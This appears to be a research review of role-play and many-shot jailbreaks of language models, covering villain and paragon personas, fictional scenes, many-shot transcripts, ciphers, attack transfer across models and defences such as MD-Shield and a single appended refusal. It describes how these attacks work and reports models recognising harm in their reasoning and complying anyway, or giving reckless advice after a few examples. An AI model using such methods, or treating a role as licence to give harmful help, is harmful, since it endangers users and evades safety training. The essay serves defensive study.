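In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) object that researchers use "role-play" for several conflicting claims and seldom specify what each predicts. They also object that a system that plays a character well will, by definition, behave much like someone with that character's beliefs and desires. Both objections apply to the distinction between becoming a character and writing one, since a villain written by a good author also talks as a villain would.

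One possible criterion is persistence. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the systems people converse with are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Berger and Dung explain that a quasi-belief is one that an observer can usefully attribute from behaviour. They also credit Chalmers with the argument that a model which never drops a character has realised that character rather than merely playing it. By that standard, the saloon dealer, who appears in every conversation, comes closest to being realised, and a role assigned for one question is the furthest from it. It remains unclear how much persistence is enough.

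Berger and Dung are mainly concerned with deception, where a fictional frame can limit the damage. They discuss a model that plays a secret agent and lies to someone it addresses as "Mr. President". The lie deceives a fictional president, and the user can step out of the game. But any reader can use a working method for marking cards, whether the author or a character explains it. For such requests, the difference between author and character affects how a developer should repair the model, but not how harmful the answer is.

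### The same tasks with a saint, a villain and a scene

*Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026, Findings of the ACL) varied the character's morals. It used 80 well-known characters from Moral RolePlay, a benchmark on which models have performed worse when portraying villains. There were 20 characters in each of four groups: moral paragons such as Superman, flawed but good characters such as Sherlock Holmes, egoists such as Jack Sparrow, and villains such as Voldemort. The study paired each character with the five most fitting tasks from a pool of 60 harmful ones, making 400 cases.

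Eight models received the tasks with no role, with a role, and with a role plus a scene written around the task. GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Its verdicts on 200 sampled answers agreed closely with human labels (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although two of the researchers did the labeling.

| Harmful answers (%) | No role | Paragon | Paragon in a scene | Villain | Villain in a scene |
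|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.6 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 46.1 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 74.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.9 | 40.0 | 16.0 | 89.9 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 | 35.4 | 14.0 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.7 | 18.9 | 18.5 | 35.9 | 57.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro-Character | 61.8 | 36.0 | 25.0 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| CoSER-8B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 40.0 |
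| Mean (calculated) | 39.5 | 21.2 | 16.3 | 55.0 | 63.5 |

The tasks come from a collection of persuasive attack prompts, which may explain why several models complied with about half of them even without being given a role to play.

The most informative result here comes from kindly characters, which the 2023 persona-modulation study did not include. All eight models gave fewer harmful answers when playing a paragon than when given no role, consistent with the signature prediction.

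The results for villains are less clear. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers less often as a villain than with no role, and its highest rates were for egoists (60.0% with the role alone, 76.1% in a scene). Perhaps a famous villain's name makes that model more cautious than a likeable rogue's does.

Each character received tasks that suited it, so the villains might have had easier ones. Qin and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-32B. With no role, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of the paragons' tasks and 60% of the villains' tasks. When the researchers swapped the tasks, paragons complied with 18% of the villains' tasks, compared with 27% of their own, and villains complied with 59% of either set. Good characters therefore still had a protective effect. The harmful effect of bad characters is less clear in this test, because 59% is no higher than the rate with no role and far below the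 86% to 90% that the same model reached in the main results. The researchers caution against merging the two sets of figures but do not explain the gap.

Placing a villain in a fictional scene raised the mean rate by 8.5 points compared with the column without a scene, but most of the increase came from CoSER-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, and four of the eight models moved by less than four points. Placing a paragon in a scene lowered the mean by 4.9 points. On average, the scene seems to strengthen the character, whether villain or paragon. If fiction made any request look innocent, both rates should have risen.

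Chowdhury and colleagues found that the character itself played a smaller part. They divided their role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and output, then tested all eight combinations on the same requests in four open-weight models. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4. Compliance had less room to rise by then, so that figure may understate the persona's effect. Even so, much of the increase did not require a persona. The scenarios were professional settings, such as military intelligence or historical case analysis, in which the Assistant can work without becoming anyone else. Much of the success of prompts that researchers classify as role-play may therefore come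 from something other than a change of character.

The same researchers looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for a difference between acting out a scenario and analysing one. Transferring the outputs of a few internal components between the two kinds of prompt cut harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points. But transfers between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed compliance, so the researchers could not attribute the effect specifically to the difference between acting and analysing.

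Neither study includes the most direct comparison, in which a model is given the same request twice, once told to be the villain and once asked to write a story about him. In Qin and colleagues' scenes, the model still speaks as the character.

Two of the study's eight models, Doubao-1.5-pro-Character and CoSER-8B, are built for role-play, which makes them the closest to the saloon dealer. Doubao had the highest rate of harmful answers of any model when given no role, and playing a villain raised its rate further. CoSER gave almost no harmful answers without a scene, but with one its rate was 40.0% when it played villains and 12.0% even when it played paragons. CoSER also scored only 0.09 out of 1 for staying in character without a scene, so it may hardly have been playing the parts. Optimising a model for role-play evidently does not determine whether it still refuses harmful requests in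 character. The study also did not test long conversations, which is how people normally use such products.

### Recognising the risk and complying anyway

Four of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. Qin and colleagues had the judge check this reasoning for excuses and for signs that the model had identified the request as harmful. They took the excuses from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which lists eight ways people excuse their own harmful conduct. One is moral justification, which means portraying harm as serving a higher purpose. The researchers adapted it to mean arguing that the model must comply to stay faithful to its character. Another is disregard of consequences, which here means dismissing the harm because the situation is fictional.

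| Villains in a scene (%) | Reasoning notes the risk | Moral justification | Disregard of consequences | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 8.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0 | 92.0 | 6.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1 | 93.9 | 3.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.9 | 17.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Moral justification appeared in 73.2% of cases on average, followed by disregard of consequences at 4.5% and euphemism at 3.5%. The researchers write in their introduction that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the model identified harm and then justified itself morally. That cannot be right as worded, because the three models other than GPT-OSS-20B noted a risk too seldom for both to occur in 92% of successes. The figure matches those three models' average rate of moral justification, whether or not they noted a risk.

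The central finding does not depend on it. If 66.0% of Qwen3-32B's cases contain a noted risk and 86.0% end in a harmful answer, at least 52% must contain both. The same arithmetic gives at least 47% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 28% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B's results show that recognizing a risk can also lead to refusal, although the model scored poorly for staying in character and may have left the role before any excuse could arise.

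It is less clear that the justification causes the compliance. Qwen3-8B produced it in 93.9% of cases but gave harmful answers in only 73.5%, so in at least a fifth of cases it justified compliance without giving a harmful answer. A model told to play a part will naturally mention the part when it reasons, and some of these mentions may have been labeled as justifications. Qin and colleagues did find that their full set of labels predicted Qwen3-32B's harmful answers better than a simple record of whether the model stayed in character.

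The excuse a model gives might indicate whether it was writing a character or being one. An author would naturally say that it is only a story, but the models hardly ever used that excuse. Staying true to the role, however, is an actor's reason for helping with a crime, since a real villain would do it out of greed or spite. The judge's definition of moral justification covers loyalty to both the character's goals and the role, so the label doesn't distinguish the villain's motive from the actor's.

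These cases are further evidence against the original one-mechanism account, since a model that has just written that a request is dangerous has not classified it as harmless. The two-level account can explain them if the model is playing a character who recognizes the harm and does not mind it, provided that the gate weakens when that character speaks. But the revised one-mechanism account, in which every attack weakens refusal, fits these cases equally well.

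A model can also recognise harm and comply without being given a role. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes reasoning models that do this when the user has not tried to deceive them. In one example, a model notes that a request about stealing credit card data is problematic, then assumes that its purpose is security. Other models decide that the question is hypothetical or meant for fiction. In these cases, the Assistant supplies the fictional frame itself, without taking on another character.

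All of this evidence relies on visible reasoning, which may not reflect what drove the answer. When Qin and colleagues hid the answers, a judge reading only the reasoning correctly predicted whether the model would comply 93.5% of the time. But a model that was already going to comply could write an equally predictive excuse. Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether models treat such reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts or as working notes for producing its behaviour, so it is unclear whose recognition of harm the reasoning records. The behaviour itself does not depend on written reasoning. Llama-3.1-70B, which produces none, showed a similar jump in harmful answers, from 35.4% with flawed but good characters to 76.1% with egoists.

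### Refusing in character

If a model can refuse a harmful request while staying in character as a villain, then playing a villain doesn't require helping the user do harm. Qin and colleagues tried to train this behavior into MD-Shield, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B. They had GPT-4 rewrite successful jailbreaks into 180 examples in which the character notices the pull to comply for the sake of the role, checks whether the harm would be real, and rejects the role as an excuse. The character then refuses for reasons of its own, without mentioning being an AI. In one example, the fictional assassin Celaena Sardothien is asked for a defamatory letter. She scorns slander and proposes confronting the person with evidence. They also trained the model to go along with requests whose harm is purely fictional, such as a request for a magic spell.

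The researchers compared it with the original model and with two models trained on general safety reasoning, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1. Fidelity is scored from 0 to 1 and is the average of three checks: manner, values, and staying in character under pressure.

| Harmful answers / fidelity to role | Original | MD-Shield | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases, familiar characters | 25.8% / 0.95 | 8.6% / 0.98 | 10.9% / 0.96 | 5.0% / 0.93 |
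| Unfamiliar characters | 7.8% / 0.97 | 4.4% / 0.94 | 3.3% / 0.96 | 3.3% / 0.94 |
| SORRY-Bench, role-play prompts | 6.6% / 0.92 | 2.3% / 0.91 | 2.7% / 0.43 | 5.2% / 0.70 |

MD-Shield also reduced the rate of harmful answers from 40.7% to 6.0% on persuasive prompts and from 14.2% to 4.8% on jailbreaks collected from the internet. SafePath, a fourth method that only inserts a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning, did worse than no defence on the held-out cases (33.0%).

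The defence therefore lowers attack success with little or no loss of fidelity. Its advantage over ordinary safety training is narrower than the researchers imply in their summary. On their own benchmark, all three trained models kept their fidelity above 0.9, and RealSafe-R1 gave fewer harmful answers than MD-Shield. The general methods fell back on stock refusals only on SORRY-Bench. The test on unfamiliar characters is weak because the original model seldom failed it. That is puzzling, since the original Qwen3-8B averaged 46% harmful answers and a fidelity of 0.39 across the four groups in the main experiment, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

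A high fidelity score also needs interpretation, because a thief who refuses out of professional pride still sounds like a thief, even though training has given him a scruple his author may not have intended. MD-Shield separates a villain's voice from the help he would give, which is what a developer needs. The reported benchmarks consist entirely of attacks, so they don't test whether the model can still write a convincing villain in a story that couldn't harm anyone.

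## Many-shot context: a new character or a learned pattern

A chat model's next reply depends on everything in its context, including the replies it appears to have given earlier. If a long transcript shows an assistant answering many questions it should have declined, the model becomes more likely to answer the next one. The attacker can write both sides of this transcript and doesn't have to describe a character or mention role-play. This makes the attack hard to classify, because each example shows the assistant failing to refuse and also shows how a certain kind of speaker behaves.

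Researchers had already tried this with a handful of examples. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), was the first report on long transcripts. During 2023, the leading models' maximum input had grown from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, enough for hundreds of examples, or "shots". The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to four kinds of request.

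| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The method also worked on questions that gave the model no reason to refuse. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight examples of an assistant insulting people who asked innocent questions, and more than 90% of the time after 256. On yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic traits, all five models in the study, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, gave the psychopathic answer almost every time once the context held more than 128 examples.

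### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side measures how unlikely the model is to give a particular harmful answer, so a lower value is better for the attacker. *K* is a floor that the value approaches as the number of examples grows. If *K* is zero, the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes. *C* determines the line's intercept, which reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is with very few examples in the context. The exponent *α* sets the slope, which measures how quickly further examples make the answer more likely.

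An invented example shows why the difference matters to a developer. Suppose a single question has a one-word harmful answer, with *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0. With 16 examples, the right side is 8/4 = 2, so the probability of the harmful answer is e⁻², or 13.5%. Now suppose one fix doubles *C* and another instead lowers *α* to 0.1.

| Examples | No repair | Intercept raised (*C* = 16) | Slope flattened (*α* = 0.1) |
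|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 1.0% |

An attacker can cancel the effect of a higher intercept by using four times as many examples, although the change looks effective in a test with one example. With the flatter slope, the attacker would need over a billion examples to reach 36.8%.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept but left the slope about as steep. Training models to reply harmlessly after up to ten harmful examples had the same result. Larger models had steeper slopes on many tasks, which suggested that the problem might get worse as models grew.

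### Training that flattened the slope

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but reached a different conclusion about training. (Panickssery also worked on the 2024 study.) They fine-tuned the whole model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant refusing the harmful question, or answering politely after a run of insults. Half of these attacks used the model's real markers for user and assistant turns, and half used made-up ones, as an attacker would have to if the company hosting the model stripped the real markers from users' messages. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

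This time the slope changed, rising from −0.013 to +0.001 on insults. A negative slope means that more examples help the attacker. The slope also ended at or slightly above zero on two of the three sets of harmful questions. On the third it was still −0.011 after training, and the researchers estimate that an attack would start to work there at about 256 examples, which would need a context four times as long as the model's. The intercept changed less consistently. For attacks with made-up markers, it stayed at 0.37 on insults and rose from 0.05 to 0.10 on one set of harmful questions.

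Two judge models rated 3% to 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate after 48 examples of insults, compared with 97% to 100% of the fine-tuned model's replies. On the harmful questions, the share rated appropriate was 54% to 79% before fine-tuning and 96% to 99% after.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the made-up markers in their training data, and the training did not generalise without them. The length of the training attacks may also have contributed. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks as long as the ones they tested. Their result therefore doesn't show that the slope would stay flat in a context several times longer.

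### Three readings of the effect

Suppose a transcript shows a library's assistant telling forty callers what their neighbours have borrowed, and a model continues it by revealing a forty-first neighbour's loans. There are at least three ways to describe what happened.

On the character reading, the transcript is evidence about who is speaking, and the model infers that the speaker is an indiscreet librarian. Such a librarian would presumably also discuss the staff's salaries and might make a catty remark when asked about opening hours. Anil and colleagues mention a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that fits this reading. If a model draws Bayesian inferences from its context, some long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of.

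However, a simple version of this inference predicts the wrong curve. Suppose the model starts with odds of a million to one against a speaker who always answers, and each example doubles the odds in that speaker's favour. The chance of a harmful answer is then 0.1% after ten examples, 51% after 20 and 99.9% after 30. For deceptive requests, Claude 2.0's rate rose much more gradually, from 5.9% at 16 examples to 72.7% at 205. The character reading can still fit this result if the model weighs many possible speakers, or if different questions need different numbers of examples and averaging smooths the curve, but the power law is not evidence for that reading.

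On the pattern reading, the model has learned to answer a question about loans with the title of a book. Learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the network's weights, is called in-context learning, and models use it for harmless work such as translation. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on six question-answering and reasoning tests unrelated to safety. *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the law appears to be a general property of in-context learning. If the attack relies on the same mechanism, a developer might not be able to remove the vulnerability without damaging a useful ability. Ackerman and Panickssery's model is a partial counterexample, because it did as well as the original on a puzzle that it could solve only by learning from examples. Perhaps it learned an exception for bad behaviour and kept the general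 mechanism.

The fine-tuning reading compares the transcript to harmful training that lasts only as long as the context. On this reading, the examples shift the model's internal representation of the next question out of the region where it refuses. This mainly describes how the context acts, so it can overlap with the character reading. For example, Marks and colleagues explain the effects of real fine-tuning on insecure code as a change of character.

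The best way to tell these explanations apart is to test behaviour that the examples never showed. If the model has taken on a new character, that character's other traits should appear even in answers to innocent questions, whereas a learned task should extend only as far as its rule. A shift out of the refusal region could explain why the model answers other harmful questions, but not why it answers a question about opening hours rudely, since it would not have refused that question anyway.

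Some evidence already suggests that models use the transcript to infer which speaker is the user and which is the assistant. Anil and colleagues replaced the usual markers for the two roles with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal representations of these words came to resemble those of the real markers. When they tested unusual markers with insults on Claude 2.0, the attack worked at least as well as it had with the usual ones. Ackerman and Panickssery tested made-up markers on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The markers alone almost eliminated harmful answers to the three sets of harmful questions, but after a run of insults, more than half of the replies were still inappropriate. They suspect that the model resisted partly because it was too small to tell what the new markers meant.

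They also tried to defend the model by steering it with directions meant to distinguish its own words from the user's. The steering either did not affect the attack or disrupted ordinary processing too. One might have expected it to help if the character reading were right, although a crude intervention can fail for many reasons.

### Drift and the single refusal

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue for the fine-tuning reading. They projected the activations at the end of a fixed harmful question onto two axes fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the question sat among the harmful prompts when one harmful example came before it. With 16 examples it sat in a separate cluster on the harmless side, and with two, four and eight it sat in between, in order.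 They call the drift nearly linear but show it only in a plot, without distances.

Axes fitted to harmful and harmless prompts can't show whether the model's persona changed at the same time. They also don't show whether the model stopped recognising the harm or only stopped preparing to refuse.

The theoretical part of the paper builds on earlier work that treats in-context learning as a kind of training. To a first approximation, the shift that *N* examples cause in the activations *Z* for a question *x* is an average:

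$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N}{N}$$

Here *p*₁ is the push that one small step of training on the first example would give to those activations, *p*₂ is the push from the second, and so on. Because the formula averages these pushes over the *N* examples, a hundred similar examples should shift the activations about as far as ten, unless the training steps get larger as examples are added. As written, the formula doesn't explain why longer attacks work better.

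The defence is easier to assess. Chen and colleagues add one fixed example of an assistant refusing a harmful request and put it after the attacker's final question. The table gives the success rates of many-shot attacks using requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The middle column shows results for an older defence that inserts ten examples of refusal.

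| Model | No defence | Ten refusals | One refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

The defence also reduced the success rate of two attacks that escalate over several turns to 0.0% on every model. It is unclear how many harmful examples were used to measure the undefended rates. The paper gives the number as 32, but its test of longer attacks reports 63.5% for Llama at 64 examples and 39.5% for Qwen at 256. The researchers did not test the defence against attackers who know about it and adapt to it.

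The same refusal worked better the later it appeared in the context. On Llama, it lowered the rate from 63.5% to 58.0% when placed at the start, to 42.5% in the middle and to 4.2% at the end. Chen and colleagues say that the refusal pulls the representation of the question back into the safe region. That can't be literally true of models like Llama, which process text from left to right, so words after a question can't change the activations at the question itself. They can only affect later positions, including the one where the answer begins.

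That makes the example more likely to re-trigger refusal than to restore a character. If the model were adding up evidence about the speaker, ten refusals should count for more than one. A refusal just before the answer also resembles the supplied openings in Qi and colleagues' experiments, where the first few words of a refusal made even base models much safer. The defence barely changed how often Llama refused harmless prompts that look dangerous, from 9.0% to 9.2%, so the example seems to restore the gate's usual response to harmful requests rather than cause indiscriminate refusal.

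A defender of the character reading could reply that recent behaviour is better evidence than earlier behaviour of which character is speaking. Anil and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Refusals placed at the start of a 205-example attack lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%, but written warnings to the assistant, placed before and after the attack, lowered it to 2%. The warnings might work by restoring the assistant character, or they might simply prompt a refusal.

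A good test would be to add one refusal of a harmful request after a long run of examples in which the assistant insults people, then ask about Cantonese opera. The model should answer politely if the refusal restored the Assistant character, but keep insulting people if it only re-triggered the refusal gate. Chen and colleagues tested only harmful requests in their attacks, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

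### Whether the effect spreads

In an early test on Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues checked whether examples of one kind of harmful content could elicit another kind. The attack failed when they asked for deceptive content after showing only examples of discriminatory content. When they drew the examples from every harmful category except deception, it worked about as well as with deceptive examples. Most other categories they tried showed a similar pattern, although leaving out the target category often weakened the attack more.

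This favours the pattern reading, on which examples about one subject teach the model to answer questions on that subject, and varied examples teach it to answer anything. If the model were instead adopting a character, one who readily writes discriminatory material would probably not object to writing a fake review. The character reading could still fit if varied examples reveal a speaker with no limits and narrow ones reveal only a bigot, but it would then predict little that the pattern reading does not.

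Newer studies have found much broader effects from far fewer examples. Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow examples in a prompt could make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, much as fine-tuning on insecure code does. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed this up with controlled comparisons in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer was both coherent and clearly misaligned.

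| Misaligned answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Advice shown as the assistant's own answers | Same advice shown as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Money, all 64 questions | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Money, 35 unrelated questions | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Sports, all 64 questions | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Sports, 35 unrelated questions | 31.4% | 1.4% |

The unrelated questions exclude anything about money, physical risk, health or crime. In one, a person who felt isolated after moving abroad asked for help. After the reckless examples, the model advised them to cut off existing friends and force themselves to adapt. With the same text presented as documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and finding a community. Human raters who did not know which condition each answer came from found similar rates.

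That question doesn't call for a refusal, so the fine-tuning reading cannot explain the bad answer as an escape from the refusal region. A narrow rule for answering investment questions doesn't explain it either. A reckless adviser, however, would give bad advice on both subjects. Liu and colleagues also found that describing a misaligned persona, with no examples, produced misaligned answers 68.8% of the time in the version about money and 42.2% in the version about sports, while descriptions of a safe persona produced none.

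The source of the text also mattered, at least for some models. When the researchers told Grok 4.1 to continue the behaviour in the context, it gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the money advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but less than 2% if the advice came from a software tool. Gemini followed the advice from both sources. Grok's behaviour is consistent with the model treating its own past replies, but not a tool's output, as evidence about itself.

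A looser version of the pattern reading is still possible. The model may have learned a general rule to give reckless advice on any topic, and it is hard to say how that differs from having a reckless character. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following would also explain why harmful text has an effect only when the model treats it as behaviour to continue. They do not claim to have identified a single internal mechanism.

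The two-level account could reconcile their results with those on Claude 2.0. Liu and colleagues mostly asked innocent questions, where a change of character is enough to produce a bad answer. Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive content, which the gate would normally block. Narrow examples might change the character but leave the gate in place for other kinds of harm, and varied examples might be necessary to weaken it for all of them. This is only a hypothesis, because the models are nearly three years apart. One could test it by giving a single model the same narrow examples and then asking it both kinds of question.

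Liu and colleagues also found no spread in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Several smaller open-weight models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

### Whether the shift builds up with context

The persistence prediction is that a change of character builds up as the context grows. Compliance clearly built up in Claude 2.0, and Chen and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-7B's rate rise from 22.0% at 32 examples to 39.5% at 256. But Llama-3.1-8B's rate peaked at 64 examples. Models also improve in the same gradual way on harmless tasks, without any change of character, so a rising curve is weak support for the prediction.

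The trait changes in Gemini 3.1 Pro are better evidence of a new character, but they did not keep growing as examples were added. With the money examples, the gap between the two presentations was largest at two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts as the model refused more often. A few examples are apparently enough to suggest a reckless adviser, while the model may be more likely to recognize a long series as suspicious. For this model, at least, the prediction is wrong about the effect of adding more examples.

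The prediction also implies that gate attacks should not build up in this way, but there is little evidence on this. When Anil and colleagues attached an optimised suffix to every question in the context, it helped the attack greatly with no examples and much less with many. They suspect that the suffix's effect depended on its position in the text. When they optimised a suffix for a ten-example prompt and attached it only to the last question, it did not lose its effect in the same way. All of these experiments put the examples into one long prompt, so they don't measure how far a persona persists from turn to turn in a real conversation.

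## Which attacks carry over from one model to another

The reckless examples that changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had no such effect on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Such differences matter for the prediction that character attacks should carry over between models more widely than gate attacks do, because models learn their characters from overlapping text but learn refusal from each developer's own training. The persona prompts that Shah and colleagues developed on GPT-4 in 2023 also worked on Claude 2 and Vicuna, but testing the prediction requires more models and a comparison with gate attacks on the same requests.

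### Twenty models and 10,329 prompts

Angell and colleagues ran a much larger study. They applied 33 types of attack from the StrongREJECT benchmark to each of 313 harmful requests, for 10,329 prompts in total. They gave every prompt ten times to each of 20 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the roughly two million replies from 0 to 1, according to how much harmful help each gave with the original request. A prompt's strength is again its mean score over a model's ten replies, and its success is its highest score.

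For nearly one prompt in five, the same model's ten replies included at least one that scored 0 and at least one that scored 1. A researcher who drew a single reply from each model would therefore record many failures to transfer that were due only to chance.

The study's main question was whether one can predict transfer from two quantities, the attack's strength on the first model (the source) and the similarity between that model and the second (the target). To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave both models 10,000 ordinary, harmless instructions and recorded each model's activations at the end of each one. For every instruction, they listed the 100 others whose activations were closest to it. Two models are similar if their lists agree:

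$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour pairs found in both models}}{\text{neighbour pairs found in either model}}$$

For example, if two models shared 50 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction, their similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33. The researchers rarely saw values above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours. The measure does not depend on the absolute position of the activations, so it can compare models of different sizes.

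They then tested how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. They counted a prompt as successful if its best score on the target was at least 0.5. They measured prediction with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful prompt was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly.

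An attack's strength on one model better predicted whether it would work on another when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The link between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but the study included only six of those, three of them 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Angell and colleagues also made one model more similar to another by training it only on the other's answers to harmless prompts. This increased transfer both for the fixed set of attacks and for suffixes they optimised on the altered model.

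The statistic measures how similar two models are in which prompts are strong against them. It does not measure how often attacks succeed. Two models that each resist 99% of the prompts could still score near 1 if the few prompts that worked on one were also the strongest on the other.

### What similarity leaves open

These results might support the two-level account. Similarity between models on harmless prompts has little to do with refusal, so if it predicts transfer, the shared weakness may lie in what the models learned from pre-training, beneath the refusal behaviour. Angell and colleagues come close to this view. They attribute jailbreaks to a flaw in how models represent text, and not merely to safety training that fails to generalise.

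However, the result covers all 33 types of attack together. Optimised suffixes, which are gate attacks, transferred better after the researchers increased similarity. If similarity helps gate attacks too, its effect does not distinguish attacks on character from attacks on refusal. The one-mechanism account also predicts that strength and similarity matter for every type of attack.

Similar models also tend to come from the same family. Their developer may have trained them on the same data, copied one from another, and given them similar safety training, any of which could make them vulnerable to the same prompts. When Angell (2026) presented the work in a recorded seminar, an audience member objected that a Llama model before refusal training and the same model afterwards would represent harmless prompts almost identically, yet only the second would refuse harmful requests. Angell accepted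 that one could construct such cases and said this was why the study used so much data. The sample contained only models with safety training, so it could not include a case as extreme as the Llama pair.

### Personas and ciphers

In the abstract of their later version, Angell and colleagues call the comparison of persona-style jailbreaks with ciphers qualitative and give no rates for either group. They attribute the wider transfer of personas to natural language in general, though it also seems to fit the idea that models share characters learned in pre-training.

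Their explanation suits their categories better, because most of what they call persona-style would not count as a character attack in this report. In the seminar, Angell said that in persona-based attacks, another model rewrites the request to appeal to the target's helpfulness, for example by citing an authority or an educational purpose. The target can remain the Assistant throughout, as it can in the framings that Franco found effective against Claude Fable 5.1.

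Angell also called these the most successful attacks, and that alone could make them look more transferable. Suppose one attack succeeds on 40% of requests and another on 5%, and results on different models are unrelated. Then 40% of the first attack's successes on one model will also succeed on a second model, compared with 5% of the other attack's. The first attack looks eight times as transferable even though the models share no weakness. To show that personas transfer better because they are personas, researchers would have to compare them with other attacks that were equally successful on the source model.

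Ciphers have a further handicap because the model has to work out what the request says before it can give a harmful answer. In Angell's example, a request for help taking over someone else's computer was written without vowels. The model did not refuse, but it misunderstood and explained an ordinary remote login tool. The StrongREJECT judge rightly gives such a reply a low score, but the failure is not evidence about the gate. Correspondingly, *When “Competency” in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, a 2024 study of ciphers, found that models that were better at deciphering were more susceptible to complex encodings.

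For example, if a cipher gets past refusal 80% of the time on each of three models, which can decode it 90%, 30% and 5% of the time, its success rates will be 72%, 24% and 4%. The cipher will seem to depend on the quirks of one model, even though it gets past refusal equally often on all three. The models tested ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, so they probably differed substantially in decoding ability. A simple control would be to test whether each model can decode harmless messages, then compare only the models that can.

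### A persona that did not travel

One prompt in the set does assign a character, an amoral chatbot inside a story, and it also forbids refusals and apologies. According to Angell, it worked extremely well on about three to six of the 20 models. These included Qwen2.5-7B, where its average strength was close to 0.9, and apparently the Gemma 2 models. It was not very strong on the rest, and Llama-3.1-8B refused his example request.

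If knowing the same characters were enough for an attack to transfer between models, this prompt should have worked more widely, since the amoral chatbot is a familiar character. A model that can write such a character may still be unwilling to answer as one. But Angell picked this example partly because it showed the largest gap between models, so other persona prompts may transfer better. Some developers may also have trained their models to resist this prompt specifically, because it is well known.

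Qwen2.5-7B became much more resistant to the amoral chatbot persona after further training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to harmless prompts. The training data also included refusals of harmful requests, which may have contributed. Either way, Qwen's pre-training had not changed, so pre-training alone cannot determine whether a persona attack works.

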